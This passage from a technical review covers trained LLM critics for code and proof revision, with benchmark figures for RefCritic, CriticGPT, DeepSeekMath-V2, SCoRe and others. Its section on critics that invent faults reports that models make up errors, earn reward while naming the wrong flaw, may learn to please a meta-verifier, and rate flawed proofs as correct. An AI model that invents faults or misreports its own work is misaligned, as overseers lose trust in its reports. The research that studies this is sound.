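| Qwen2.5-Coder after imitation | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
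| Qwen2.5-Coder after imitation and reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |

The same model wrote and revised the programs for all four critics, so the differences come from what the critics wrote. Revision with the critic's feedback added 0.5 points when the critic was trained by imitation alone and 3.9 points after reinforcement learning, mainly because corruption fell. Five rounds with the trained critic raised the score to 16.2%. The trained critic also led to larger rewrites, with an average similarity of 0.31 between old and new programs, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model criticised itself. Good feedback may therefore weaken the anchoring that Verma observed.

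The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On MBPP+, where the reviser already solved 77.8% of problems, the trained critic added one point. It also raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%), so a critic trained with one reviser may not be the best critic for another.

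*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between judging an answer and improving it. Its first critic, trained by imitation, correctly judged Qwen2.5-14B's answers to the 2025 AIME 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when Qwen judged itself. Revised answers hardly improved, scoring 15.0% instead of 14.5%. The critic's feedback often identified where an error was without giving useful advice on how to fix it.

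Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, first rewarding only correct verdicts and then adding a reward for the share of revisions that were correct. Accuracy after revision rose to 18.5% in the first phase and 21.2% in the second. For a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the same phases raised accuracy from 49.1% to 55.1% and then 56.3%. On the other two mathematics tests, adding the reward for successful revisions slightly lowered this model's scores. Better verdicts therefore account for most of the stronger model's gain, and the extra phase of training may explain part of the weaker model's gain.

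Other critics are trained with similar rewards. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, discourages generic comments by giving no reward for feedback that leads to no visible improvement. Ren and colleagues preferred critiques that led to more right answers across ten trial revisions, but training both the critics and the revisers raised *SEPAL*'s average accuracy only about 0.6 points above its average with untrained critics.

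### Critics that invent faults

A critic that learns to find faults may also learn to make them up. OpenAI dealt with this problem in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise answers, which *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes. For each input, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

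The reward model estimates a critique's quality, and a higher modifier favours critiques that highlight more problems. For example, if one critique scores 2.0 with two highlights and another scores 1.4 with five, raising the modifier from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the selection from the first to the second. This search produced longer, more thorough critiques with fewer invented problems and trivial complaints, although some of both remained. The standard setting produced about four highlights per critique. If each had an independent 10% chance of being false, 34% of critiques would contain at least one false complaint.

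Mathematical proofs show how a reward can miss invented faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on the distance between its score s′ and an expert's score s:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because of a gap in the last step. A verifier that also gives 0.5 but identifies a correct step as the error earns full reward. A reviser that acted on this feedback would leave the gap and might damage the correct step.

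To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported existed and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier rated the analyses both in training and for this measurement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what that particular model rates highly.

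The model that writes the proofs also learned to assess its own work. Its reward weights the proof's score at 0.76 and an honest self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model reports the flaws and nothing if it rates the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors in them.

Rewarding a critic for successful revisions also gives some protection against invented faults, because the critic gets no reward when one leads the reviser to break a working program. But the reward does not penalise an invented fault that the reviser ignores, and a more compliant reviser might act on it. Training a critic to imitate critiques does not give even this partial protection. In the programming experiment, it raised the corruption rate from 23% to 38%, although the imitated critiques had drawn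 on real test results.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less able to recognise right answers over repeated rounds of checking. Selection probably explains part of this. Checking stops once the model accepts an answer, so any right answers still being checked are ones it has already wrongly rejected. Even so, self-correction fixed more answers than it made wrong in these tests.

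### Comparisons at an equal budget

SCoRe has the clearest comparison with voting. Kumar and colleagues allowed 32 solutions per problem and either took a majority vote over 32 fresh attempts or revised each of 16 attempts once before voting. Voting over fresh attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and revising before voting raised it by 10.5. The 3.1-point difference is good evidence that trained revision can improve on voting alone. The two methods used the same number of solutions but not exactly the same amount of computation, because the model also had to read each first attempt before revising it.

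Tang and colleagues report results for both voting and revised answers, but the two methods use different amounts of compute. With Qwen2.5-14B, one answer revised with the trained critic's help was more accurate than a vote over eight fresh answers on all three mathematics tests. On the 2025 AIME, the revised answer scored 21.2% and the vote 19.2%. With the stronger reasoning model, the vote was more accurate on all three tests, scoring 61.6% on the AIME against 56.3% for revision. The critic helped that model more as a filter. Accuracy reached 65.2% when answers the critic marked as wrong were removed before a vote over eight, although this also required eight critiques.

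The main results of Xie and colleagues don't compare critique with spending the same amount of computation on new programs. Critique came out ahead when they simulated this comparison, but even the weak critic in the simulation corrected 15% of wrong programs per round, whereas the trained critic corrected about 5% in the real experiment. The simulation therefore doesn't establish whether five rounds of critique would beat new attempts with equal computation.

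In *ReCrit*, Xu and colleagues add a model call after revision, in which a separately trained model reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final answer. With this step, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.6%. Corrections rose from 8.1% to 13.5% of all questions, but corruptions also rose, from 1.7% to 4.6%. The untrained model scored 45.4% without the extra call, so 53.0% is the fairer comparison.

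Work on mathematical proof uses the most computation. For its hardest problems, *DeepSeekMath-V2* starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and writes a revised proof for each pair, repeating this for up to 16 rounds. This could produce more than 8,000 revised proofs for one problem. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues had experts grade these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own verifier. But they did not compare the system with a search that used the same computation to write new proofs and used the verifier only to choose among them. That comparison would have measured how much the revisions added.
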